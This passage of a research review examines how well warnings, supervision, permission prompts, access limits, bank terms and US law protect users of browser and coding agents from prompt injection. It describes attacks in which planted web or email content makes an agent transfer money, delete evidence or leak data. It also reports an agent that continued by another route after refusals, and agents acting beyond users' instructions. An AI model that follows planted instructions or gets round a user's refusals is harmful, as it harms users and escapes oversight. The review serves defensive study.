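Technical expertise did not appear to help either. Among people who saw the static disclaimer, those with advanced technical expertise noticed 6.8% of attacks, and the others noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and forget to question how the agent produced it. The evidence for a paradox is weak, because the gap could easily be due to chance and the two groups did partly different work. The researchers reserved one set of tasks, on coding and medicine, for people with relevant backgrounds. Still, Willison's objection on behalf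 of non-programmers looks too narrow, because people with technical training also missed most of the attacks.

### Why alerts helped more in some tasks

The alert made a large difference in some tasks and very little in others.

| Task | Noticed with static disclaimer | Noticed with interruptive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Travel booking | 7.9% | 15% |
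| Email | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Someone who sees an alert about a cover letter can reread it and find the odd spelling in seconds. They would have to look up the competitor's price to catch the inflated fare. Many people who have just been interrupted will not do that, especially if the agent's comparison looks reasonable.

This explanation is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways. In the email task, the attacker told the agent to delete the evidence, so a participant who checked the mailbox after the attack might have found nothing wrong. The timing of the alert may have mattered more in that task than the effort of checking.

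If the group sizes in the paper's tables are right, only about 20 people saw the alert in each task, so 15% would be three people and 50% would be ten. The difference between the easiest and hardest tasks is probably real, but the percentages for individual tasks are very rough.

### How a warning can reassure

Li and colleagues found that some participants trusted AI systems more after the experiment than before it, particularly those who had missed an attack after seeing the persistent reminder or the interruptive alert. One participant in a technical job wrote that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants apparently took the warning as a sign that the system was protecting them.

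A driver who sees a low tyre pressure warning may reasonably but wrongly infer that the car will also warn them if anything else goes wrong. Likewise, a person who reads an alert, looks for a problem and finds none may conclude that everything is in order. An alert that doesn't specify what to check can therefore leave users more exposed than before, because they will be less careful next time.

Li and colleagues also report that people who saw the alert found the experience more pleasant overall, and infer that users value being interrupted for their protection. But people who missed the attack gave a higher rating (4.59 out of 5) than those who noticed it (3.96). Developers should therefore be careful about using satisfaction surveys to choose between warnings, since a warning that reassures people without helping them could easily score higher.

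### Weaknesses of the experiment

Li and colleagues showed that the other warnings did better than the static disclaimer. Because every participant received some kind of warning, the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer is better than no warning, which a developer would need to know before relying on one. Its effect was probably small, since three-quarters of the people given the disclaimer did not notice it.

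The group sizes are also inconsistent. According to the text, random assignment produced three balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results tables list 183, 60 and 60. The overall detection rate of 14.1% matches the uneven groups, whereas the balanced ones would have given about 17.8%. The uneven split matters because equal random assignment would almost never produce it. The researchers may have recruited some people separately, so the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

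The alert's advantage over the disclaimer is too large to dismiss as chance under either set of numbers. Its advantage over the persistent reminder is much less certain. The tables give 45 of 180 tasks for the alert and 36 of 180 for the reminder.

Every task in the experiment contained an attack, so the results also don't show how often an alert would make people distrust an agent that hadn't been attacked. A real product would have to detect suspicious output before showing an alert, and it would miss some attacks and interrupt some harmless tasks.

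Participants were handling invented emails for about €9 an hour and had nothing of their own to lose. Many would probably take more care with their own bank statements. However, other parts of the experiment made attacks easier to notice than in ordinary life. Real attacks are rare, so a user may go months without seeing one and stop looking. The questions about unusual output were also a hint. In the example questionnaire for the cover-letter task, a later question reveals that hidden content had altered one of the letters. If participants answered it before starting their next task, they began that task with a stronger warning than any of the three being tested.

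### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Dark patterns are website designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent box ticked in advance or an item added to the shopping basket. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* describes an experiment in which 22 people encountered 16 dark patterns on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each person did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

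The participants watched recordings of Operator rather than the live agent. They could pause the video, signal approval by letting it play, or skip the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. The researchers did not tell them that the experiment was about manipulation.

On average, people avoided about 72% of the manipulative designs when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. The paper states that people did better when overseeing Operator in 14 of 16 tasks, but its results table shows an improvement in 10, a tie in 4 and a decline in 2.

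The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of oversight, because it also replaced a person's own clicking with Operator's. In an earlier phase, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 designs without help, so an overseer could add little there. It had stopped to ask the user about the other five, which makes them the best test of what the person contributed.

| Design about which Operator had asked the user | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
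|---|---|---|
| Setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |

The average for these five designs rose from 33% to 54%. People made better decisions when overseeing the agent, but they still fell for the manipulation almost half the time. Only about a dozen people faced each design in each condition, so the results for individual designs are unreliable. The pattern makes sense, though, because a ticked box is easy to see and question, while a person who believes that a site requires registration will approve the agent's request to register.

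Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention. Some looked only at the product Operator had chosen and missed the manipulation elsewhere on the page. One participant explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." When asked whether they had noticed a manipulative design, participants said no 66% of the time when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone.

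The screen made this worse by showing Operator's written plan beside its actions. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Participants often intervened when something unexpected happened, such as Operator accepting terms without scrolling through them, but otherwise tended to let it continue.

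These participants had little to do but watch a short video. A user who has handed over a task so they can do something else will probably notice less. A planted instruction in an email that the user never opens may also be harder to catch than a manipulative web page.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four ways of overseeing an agent with 48 people on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions when oversight was built around a plan, but plans did not improve people's ability to stop such actions on the screen by as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement. A plan can still help a user who never catches a mistake, by preventing some mistakes from happening.

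### Careful checks that miss the fault

People who do check an agent's work may check the wrong thing. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, October 2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made an automatic test fail, and in two it had a fault that the test did not catch.

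The researchers told participants beforehand that the test covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee correct code, which was in effect a fairly specific static disclaimer. Participants still fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults for which the researchers had results. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong.

Carelessness does not explain most of these failures, since participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges but wrongly ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work might not reveal this. A participant had to think to enter a charge and an equal refund, then notice that the balance was not zero.

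Dissanayake and colleagues examined where participants' checking failed. Participants looked at a risk relevant to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault. They recognised the fault in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. The other two successful fixes came from more general checks. The largest drop came early, when people had to decide what might be wrong, and advice to "review" an agent's work doesn't help them decide.

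A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a task in which the test had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it is only weak evidence that trust returns quickly after one success.

Practice with feedback looked more promising. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They did not check more often, but they recognised more of the faults they found. Some of the gain may have come from growing used to the tasks. Users of a browser agent rarely get such feedback, because when they miss an attack, the task appears to have succeeded.

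### How far the coding results apply to browsing

We can infer little about browser agents from the 39% success rate. Even within the experiment, the share of faults fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Fixing code also takes programming skill, and advanced programmers did better than beginners, whereas users need no special skill to notice that an email is about to go to a stranger.

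In other respects, problems are easier to catch in code. The programmer can inspect it for as long as they want and test it before anyone uses it. A browser agent's action may be over in a second, and a sent email cannot be taken back. Nobody was trying to hide the faults in the code, whereas an attacker may try to hide what a browser agent has done.

The mismatch between confidence and accuracy appears to carry over to web tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that can operate a browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error occurred when the agent could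 not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to make errors easier to find. Their new display listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and listed the assumptions the agent had made. People who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the old display. But participants' overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73%, and those who wrongly accepted an answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6.

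The display may have reassured people for the same reason the alerts did in Li and colleagues' experiment. A row of green ticks looks like proof that someone has checked the work, but the ticks were based on the agent's own account of what it had done, which could be false in an attack. In an earlier study by the same team, many participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

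These were small studies of honest mistakes, and participants missed many errors even though they knew their job was to judge whether the answer was right. A user who isn't looking for an error is unlikely to do better, and the worst errors may be the hardest to see. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the least noticeable.

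### Which advice the experiments support

Of the advice given to users, supervising the agent has the least support from the experiments. People can oversee an agent with some success when the trouble is visible on the page and they have nothing else to do, but many users hand over a task so that they can do something else. Telling people to "stay alert" also doesn't tell them what to look for, and participants who were checking often looked in the wrong place.

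The advice to review confirmation requests has more support, although it depends heavily on the request. The browser studies show that an interruption can change what most people do, and Li and colleagues found that it helps more when people can check the problem quickly. But users only had to acknowledge their alert, and they did not test a request that shows the recipient and attachments before an email is sent. Such a request should do better than 25%, since the user would not have to search for the evidence. How much better is unknown, and approval fatigue could reduce the benefit if the agent asked too often.

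None of the experiments directly tested whether limiting an agent's access makes people safer, but the results are strong indirect evidence that it does, because limits work even if the user doesn't notice an attack. The user decides on them once, before the task, when nothing is competing for their attention.

There is less evidence on narrow instructions. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that agreeing on a plan in advance can prevent some problems. In the aquarium task, the agent filled gaps in the request with its own assumptions, and a user who had added "tell me if you can't find a price" might have avoided the wrong answer. But these experiments concern ordinary mistakes, and they don't show that careful wording would stop an attacker.

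## Surveys and observed use: whether people follow the advice

Surveys and usage records can show how people treat agents in their own work and accounts, but much of this evidence is about programmers, who adopted agents early, or people who use chatbots that only answer questions.

### Whether users read the guidance

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. The students thought aloud while they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip, then answered questions. Copilot worked as a chatbot and took no actions on their behalf. None of the students mentioned using Microsoft's material to learn how to write prompts. They had learned by trial and error, from friends or on social media.

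The interviews covered prompting, not security, so they don't show that people skip warnings. The worry they suggest is that people learn very little about prompt injection from trial and error. It can teach them to write better prompts because a bad answer is usually easy to see, but a missed attack gives no such sign. Citations also made Copilot's answers seem more reliable to the students, who felt no need to check the citations.

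Two studies looked at agents that take actions. In one, *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in China who had used products such as Operator and Claude's computer use. Fourteen were men and eleven had a postgraduate degree. Many still had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared, which the researchers linked to users not having examined the privacy policies. One participant foresaw that someone who took control of the browser could send email from a logged-in account, so people can sense the danger without having read about it.

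In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) asked 31 people to try the kinds of task that agents are advertised for, using Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. Participants were generally impressed, but their idea of how such a product works did not always match what the agents could do. A user with the wrong idea of what an agent can do will find it hard to apply a warning about what it may get wrong.

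### Whether users limit access

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 and analysed answers from 906 people who used a chatbot at least once a week. The survey covered chatbot use, not agent use, and took place half a year before OpenAI released Operator.

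| What regular users reported | At work | In leisure time |
|---|---|---|
| Connected the chatbot to another program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Connected it to email | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Connected it to a program and also gave it content they had not created | 12.0% | 8.3% |

People in the last row come closest to the arrangement Anthropic describes as risky, in which an AI system can both read a stranger's text and do something harmful. But Grosse and Ebert asked about the two habits separately, so someone who uploaded a stranger's PDF in May and connected a calendar in June would count, even if the chatbot never had both at once. The figures may therefore overstate how many people were exposed in 2024, though they probably understate it today because developers have made such connections a main feature of their products.

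At work, the only factor that significantly predicted whether people connected a program was whether their employer allowed chatbots. Technical confidence and concern about privacy did not predict it. An employer's policy may therefore influence access more than a warning meant to worry employees more.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can change files and run commands. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026 and then ran a survey that 115 practitioners completed, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

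These practitioners' stated limits are close to what developers recommend. Of those surveyed, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same of email or other personal information. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access.

However, a programmer loses little by refusing an agent access to email, because the agent can usually fix code without it. The survey shows that people accept limits on access that the work doesn't require, but it is weaker evidence of what they do when the agent needs that access to finish the task.

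Marketing can also encourage the access that cautious advice discourages. According to AI Agent Index's *Comet*, Perplexity advertises its Comet browser for "wrangling inboxes" and "staying on top of finances". *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) draws on hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet to study who uses its agent, how intensively and for what. Such records can show how popular a use is, but not whether users had seen advice against it.

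### AI agents in customers' bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for Axios, that major American banks were finding unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Mills relied largely on anonymous sources, who said that some banks had also seen agents ring call centres or take actions that appeared to go beyond the user's instructions.

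The report is good evidence that some people use agents this way, which Anthropic's help articles advise against. It can't show how common the practice is, because Mills doesn't say how many accounts or agents were involved. In an interview with CBS News for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026), Mills said that many cases were simply customers handing over a username or password. The interview clarifies Mills's report but doesn't independently confirm it.

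The report also doesn't show whether these customers had seen a warning. Some may have read one and decided to take the risk, and others may have used a product whose developer gave no such advice. Anthropic's own message is mixed, since it now offers a beta feature that links bank accounts to Claude.

Mills does not report any customer losing money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents" on its platforms, while bank executives called the situation horrifying. These statements are compatible if the executives were worried mainly about what agents could do. Many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions, so an apparently independent action could be an attack, a mistake or an instruction that the bank never saw. For the same reason, banks probably miss some agents, especially those working in the customer's own browser, where the customer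 is already logged in.

Several banks no longer rely on customers to be careful. Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. Read-only access would stop a deceived agent from transferring money, whether or not its user had read a help article, but the agent could still leak what it reads.

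### Whether users review permission requests

Salerno and colleagues' survey gives the most detailed account of how people respond when an agent asks for approval. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
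| Look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| Look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

Fewer than half of respondents said they read requests carefully, though elsewhere in the survey 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some respondents seem to count less than careful reading as close attention. Actual care is probably lower than either figure, since people are more likely to overstate their diligence than understate it.

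Most practitioners review actions more carefully when they could do damage, which is a sensible way to use limited attention. But this depends on recognizing the danger, so an attacker who can make a harmful action appear routine would face a less careful review.

In the interviews, people explained why their attention lapses. One complained that reviewing defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a three-hour deadline, they would read nothing and test the result afterwards. Someone who read every request said doing so was exhausting.

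One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. An agent that finds a harmless alternative is working as it should, but users who can't tell that from evasion have less reason to take the next request seriously.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Usage records show what people do, whereas survey respondents can overstate how careful they are. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its programming agent. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic infers from the high rate that many people approve prompts without reading them, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

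The approval rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 requests. The first receives 30 harmful ones, refuses them all and approves the rest. The second receives five harmful ones and approves them all, but refuses 30 harmless requests because they look slow or unnecessary. Both users approve 97% of requests, but only the first caught any harmful ones. To tell them apart, a developer would need to know what share of harmful requests each user refuses.

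If very few of an agent's requests are dangerous, even a perfect reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate may be harmless. There is some evidence for this explanation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and programmers had built on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see what happened outside its own systems.

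Other evidence points to inattention, including Anthropic's finding that paid testers stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The remaining prompts should be somewhat less routine than the ones users silenced, which makes the 97% approval rate a little more worrying.

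Both explanations are probably true, since a long run of harmless requests is what produces approval fatigue.

Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. They may pay more attention when there is something substantial to judge. But a programmer may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the figure is not evidence that users would catch a malicious step.

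Anthropic also found that supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted Claude also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving each step.

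That reading is fair for ordinary programming errors but less convincing for attacks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is suspicion of an attack, so people who steer an agent's work closely may still not be in the habit of looking for planted instructions.

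Anthropic has also compared manual and automatic approval in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checks. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs overall. But they provide no evidence that asking people to approve each action made those sessions safer.

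These records all come from programming or mixed business uses, so they are only a rough guide to browser agents, just as the coding experiments are. Many people who use a browser agent have never had to think about permissions at work.

### Why ignoring the advice can be rational

People who skip these checks may be acting reasonably. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that users who reject security advice are often making a sound economic choice. The advice protects people from direct losses to attacks, but Herley judged the effort of following it to be a far greater burden. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims.

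In *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), an article about this work, Herley accepts that a strong password is harder to guess but says it is unclear whether the benefit outweighs the burden on users. The same question applies to agents, since supervising one can prevent some losses and still be a bad use of a person's time.

The argument is especially strong for agents because people use them to save effort. If an agent saves five minutes on a task and the user spends three minutes watching it, the user loses more than half the benefit.

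### A hypothetical year of supervision

A person who gives an agent 200 tasks a year and supervises each for three minutes spends ten hours a year supervising. If they value their time at $20 an hour, that time is worth $200.

Suppose also, using invented numbers, that an unsupervised agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a serious loss, and that supervision prevents half of such losses. The expected yearly saving from supervision is the chance of a loss times its size times the share that supervision prevents.

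| Size of the loss | Expected loss per year | Expected saving from supervision | Cost of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500, all borne by the user | $5 | $2.50 | $200 |
| $50,000, all borne by the user | $500 | $250 | $200 |
| $500 borne by the user and $49,500 by clients | $5 for the user, $495 for clients | $2.50 for the user, $247.50 for clients | $200 |

In the first row, ignoring the advice is clearly reasonable, because the user would spend time worth $200 to save $2.50. Supervision would be worth that time only if the chance of losing $500 were above 80% a year.

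In the second row, the chance of a loss is still only 1%, but the loss is so large that supervision now saves $50 more than it costs. The case for supervision is stronger than this difference suggests if losing $50,000 would mean losing a home or business, because averaging counts one ruinous loss the same as a hundred small ones with the same total. The case is weaker if people supervise poorly. If they prevented only a quarter of losses, the expected saving would fall to $125, less than supervision costs.

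The third row has the same total loss as the second, but almost all of it falls on other people. The user might be an accountant whose agent leaks clients' tax records. Supervision is worthwhile when everyone's losses are counted, but the accountant, counting only personal losses, would still be spending $200 of effort to save $2.50. The accountant could understand the warning and still have little financial reason to follow it, unless clients could recover their losses or take their business elsewhere. Herley's argument explains the accountant's choice but doesn't justify it, because the clients never agreed to the risk.

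Supervision would be more worthwhile if the advice were better targeted. If only 20 of the 200 tasks involved a mailbox or money, and those carried nearly all the risk, supervising each for three minutes would take one hour and cost $20. That would be well worth it in the second row, even if supervision prevented only a quarter of losses, but still not in the first row.

Limiting the agent's access can cost even less. Setting up a separate browser profile without sensitive logins might take ten minutes, or about $3.30 of the person's time, and would cost almost nothing after the first year. If it prevented 80% of losses, it would save $4 a year even in the first row. The calculation leaves out the value of any tasks the agent could no longer do.

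## Contracts and law: who bears the loss

Near the end of its help article on Claude in Chrome, Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all browser actions" that Claude performs on their behalf. This responsibility covers messages, published content, purchases, financial transactions, and any data that Claude reads or changes. Users are also responsible for whether Claude follows other websites' terms, including any restrictions on automated visitors.

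The phrase "on your behalf" is ambiguous. An agent that pays its user's electricity bill is clearly acting on the user's behalf. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the user's money to a stranger, it is using the user's login for the attacker's benefit, and the article doesn't specify whether the user is responsible for that too.

A help article by itself probably can't shift a loss from Anthropic to a user, because users accept the terms of service when they open an account but aren't asked to accept the article. It could become binding if the terms made it part of the agreement. It could also serve as evidence, since a developer accused of failing to warn its users would show the court what it had published.

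### What users agree to

Anthropic's contract has much the same effect as its help article. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, use of its services, including the agent's "Actions", was "solely at your own risk". Anthropic defined actions to include "software manipulation" and "system interactions", so the clause covered what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

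Anthropic also limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid. A Pro subscriber pays about $240 a year. If an agent sent $2,000 of that subscriber's money to a thief and a court applied the clause as written, the subscriber could recover at most about $240 from Anthropic, even if the limit counted a full year's payments.

Other companies' terms are similar. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek in November 2025. Two annotators answered 59 questions about each service's terms. All six companies made users liable for the system's outputs and accepted no liability for them themselves. None gave users guidance on how to meet these responsibilities, although all six could suspend or close the account of someone who failed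 to.

The paired annotators disagreed in 86 cases, about a quarter of their answers, and needed a colleague with experience of legal terms to help settle them. Some of these disagreements were simple oversights, but if researchers with a checklist differ that often, an ordinary customer has little chance of working out the same terms alone.

The companies' terms vary in detail. Treude found that OpenAI requires users to evaluate outputs for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Google disclaimed warranties like the others, but it alone of the six did not expressly offer its service "as is". Microsoft's terms also cover its other products, and Pandit and colleagues could not tell which parts applied only to Copilot. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, makes programmers responsible for ensuring that suggestions from its own Copilot don't break the law. Neither study examined Perplexity's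 terms.

Some makers of coding tools go further and require users to indemnify them. Replit's users, for example, must cover any loss the company suffers because of how they used its platform. If a browser agent came with such a clause and leaked an accountant's client records, the accountant might have to pay the developer's costs as well as the clients' losses.

Neither study is about browser agents. Pandit and colleagues examined generative AI services in general from an EU consumer's point of view, and focused mainly on content, such as an output that infringes copyright. A user can check content before publishing it, whereas an agent may make a bank transfer before the user has a chance to check it. Treude studied coding tools, which are a closer match because many of them act on their own. Treude argues that the terms treat whatever an agent does as the user's own act, however much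 the agent did without direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have since changed some of their terms or policies, although a preliminary check by Pandit and colleagues suggests that several of the main problems remain.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a user in the United States asks a browser agent to pay a $120 electricity bill. While looking for the supplier's payment page, the agent opens a site where an attacker has planted a false notice that the supplier has new bank details and the customer owes $2,000. The agent transfers $2,000 to the attacker. The user notices the next morning and calls the bank. The attacker ought to repay the money but has probably vanished, so the loss will fall on the bank, the developer or the user.

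In October 2026, Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share usernames or passwords with AI agents, and warned that if they did, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Keverenge points out that the warning does not override federal protection against unauthorised transfers. The warning concerns shared passwords, so it does not clearly apply to an agent working in a browser where the user has already logged in.

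Other banks have changed their contracts. Wells Fargo added a section on AI agents to its online agreement on 24 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* that the bank now treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" and warns, in capitals, that customers use agents at their own risk. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that the change applies even when the agent makes a mistake, and that several large American banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Citibank now holds customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026) in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

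The user in the example could therefore bear the loss under two contracts, one with the developer and one with the bank.

### The US rule on unauthorised transfers

Federal law limits how much a customer can lose to an unauthorised transfer, so a bank's contract does not alone determine who bears the loss. The limits are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Benton (2025) explains them in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

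A customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Someone who reports it later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised transfer, loses at most $500. After those 60 days, the customer has unlimited liability for further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

Neither a contract nor a customer's carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a debit card, allows a bank to raise these limits. Mills told CBS News that giving a password to an agent the bank has not vetted breaks the bank's terms. However, breaking the terms does not in itself remove the federal limits.

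The limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. The definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005* covers transfers that someone other than the consumer initiated without actual authority and from which the consumer received no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

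This exception applies even if the person does more than the consumer allowed. *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, an official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives a family member or co-worker as an example. As a result, someone who lends a card to a cousin for groceries has no limit on their liability if the cousin empties the account, while someone who writes the PIN on a card and loses it keeps the $50 limit.

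Customers have more protection against fraud. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, if a thief tricks a customer into revealing account details, the customer has not "furnished" access to the thief, so the thief's transfers are unauthorised. The same rule would have protected the user in the example if the planted page had tricked them into typing in their bank password. But the page tricked the agent, and how the rule applies to that is untested.

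| How a court might see the transfer | Result under Regulation E | User's share of the $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool, so the user made the transfer | Authorised | $2,000 |
| The agent's developer is a person to whom the user gave access | Not covered until the user tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers | $2,000 |
| The attacker made the transfer, and the user never gave the attacker access | Unauthorised | At most $50 after a prompt report |

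The bank could argue that the agent is a tool, like a browser or a budgeting program. Under Regulation E, a bank generally doesn't have to refund money that a fraudster persuaded a customer to send, because the customer made the transfer. The bank could say the same rule applies when a fraudster tricks the customer's agent into sending the money.

The bank could also rely on the exception for people with access. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software would not count, but the company that runs it might. The user could reply that the agent used a browser that was already logged in, so nobody gave the company a password.

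The user's best argument is that the attacker chose both the recipient and the amount. The user is no more to blame than someone tricked into giving a thief their password, and the rule protects that person. The bank would answer that the attacker never obtained the password or sent the bank an instruction. The bank's position looks somewhat stronger on the current wording, but the law requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised, which may be difficult. A panel at a banking conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could verify what customers had delegated to an agent. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

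In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises payment providers and merchants to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorised, and to ask for confirmation when a merchant or an amount is unusual. In the example, such a record would show that the user had authorised only $120, and a request for confirmation might have prevented the transfer.

Wells Fargo's new clause may not settle who bears the loss. A contract can't increase a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers, so a bank presumably can't avoid the limits on that liability just by calling every transfer authorised. Wells Fargo could reply that the clause only records permission the customer really gave. Citibank's position seems weaker if a hacker steals a customer's login from the agent's developer, because the customer gave access to the developer, not the hacker.

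Some lawyers who advise banks worry that banks will have to pay. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warned that banks could end up covering losses from agents' errors, and asked whether an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets with a customer's debit card should count as a thief. Lande noted that the customer would have to show they received no benefit, which could be hard for someone who kept the nuggets, but a user whose money went to an attacker received nothing. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

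Credit card payments fall under a different law, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50 and lets the cardholder dispute charges for goods that never arrive. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and it is unclear whether asking an agent to shop gives it that authority.

### Warnings and safe design in American law

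The user could also bring a claim against the developer. Under American product liability law, a manufacturer must give reasonable warnings about foreseeable dangers and must not sell a product that is unsafe because it lacks a reasonable safer design. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an American Law Institute summary of the law that has influenced many courts, sets out both duties. Its commentary rejects the older rule that a warning can make up for a design flaw.

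People can miss or forget even a clear warning, while a guard on a machine also protects careless workers. In the Texas tyre case, other manufacturers were already using a safer design.

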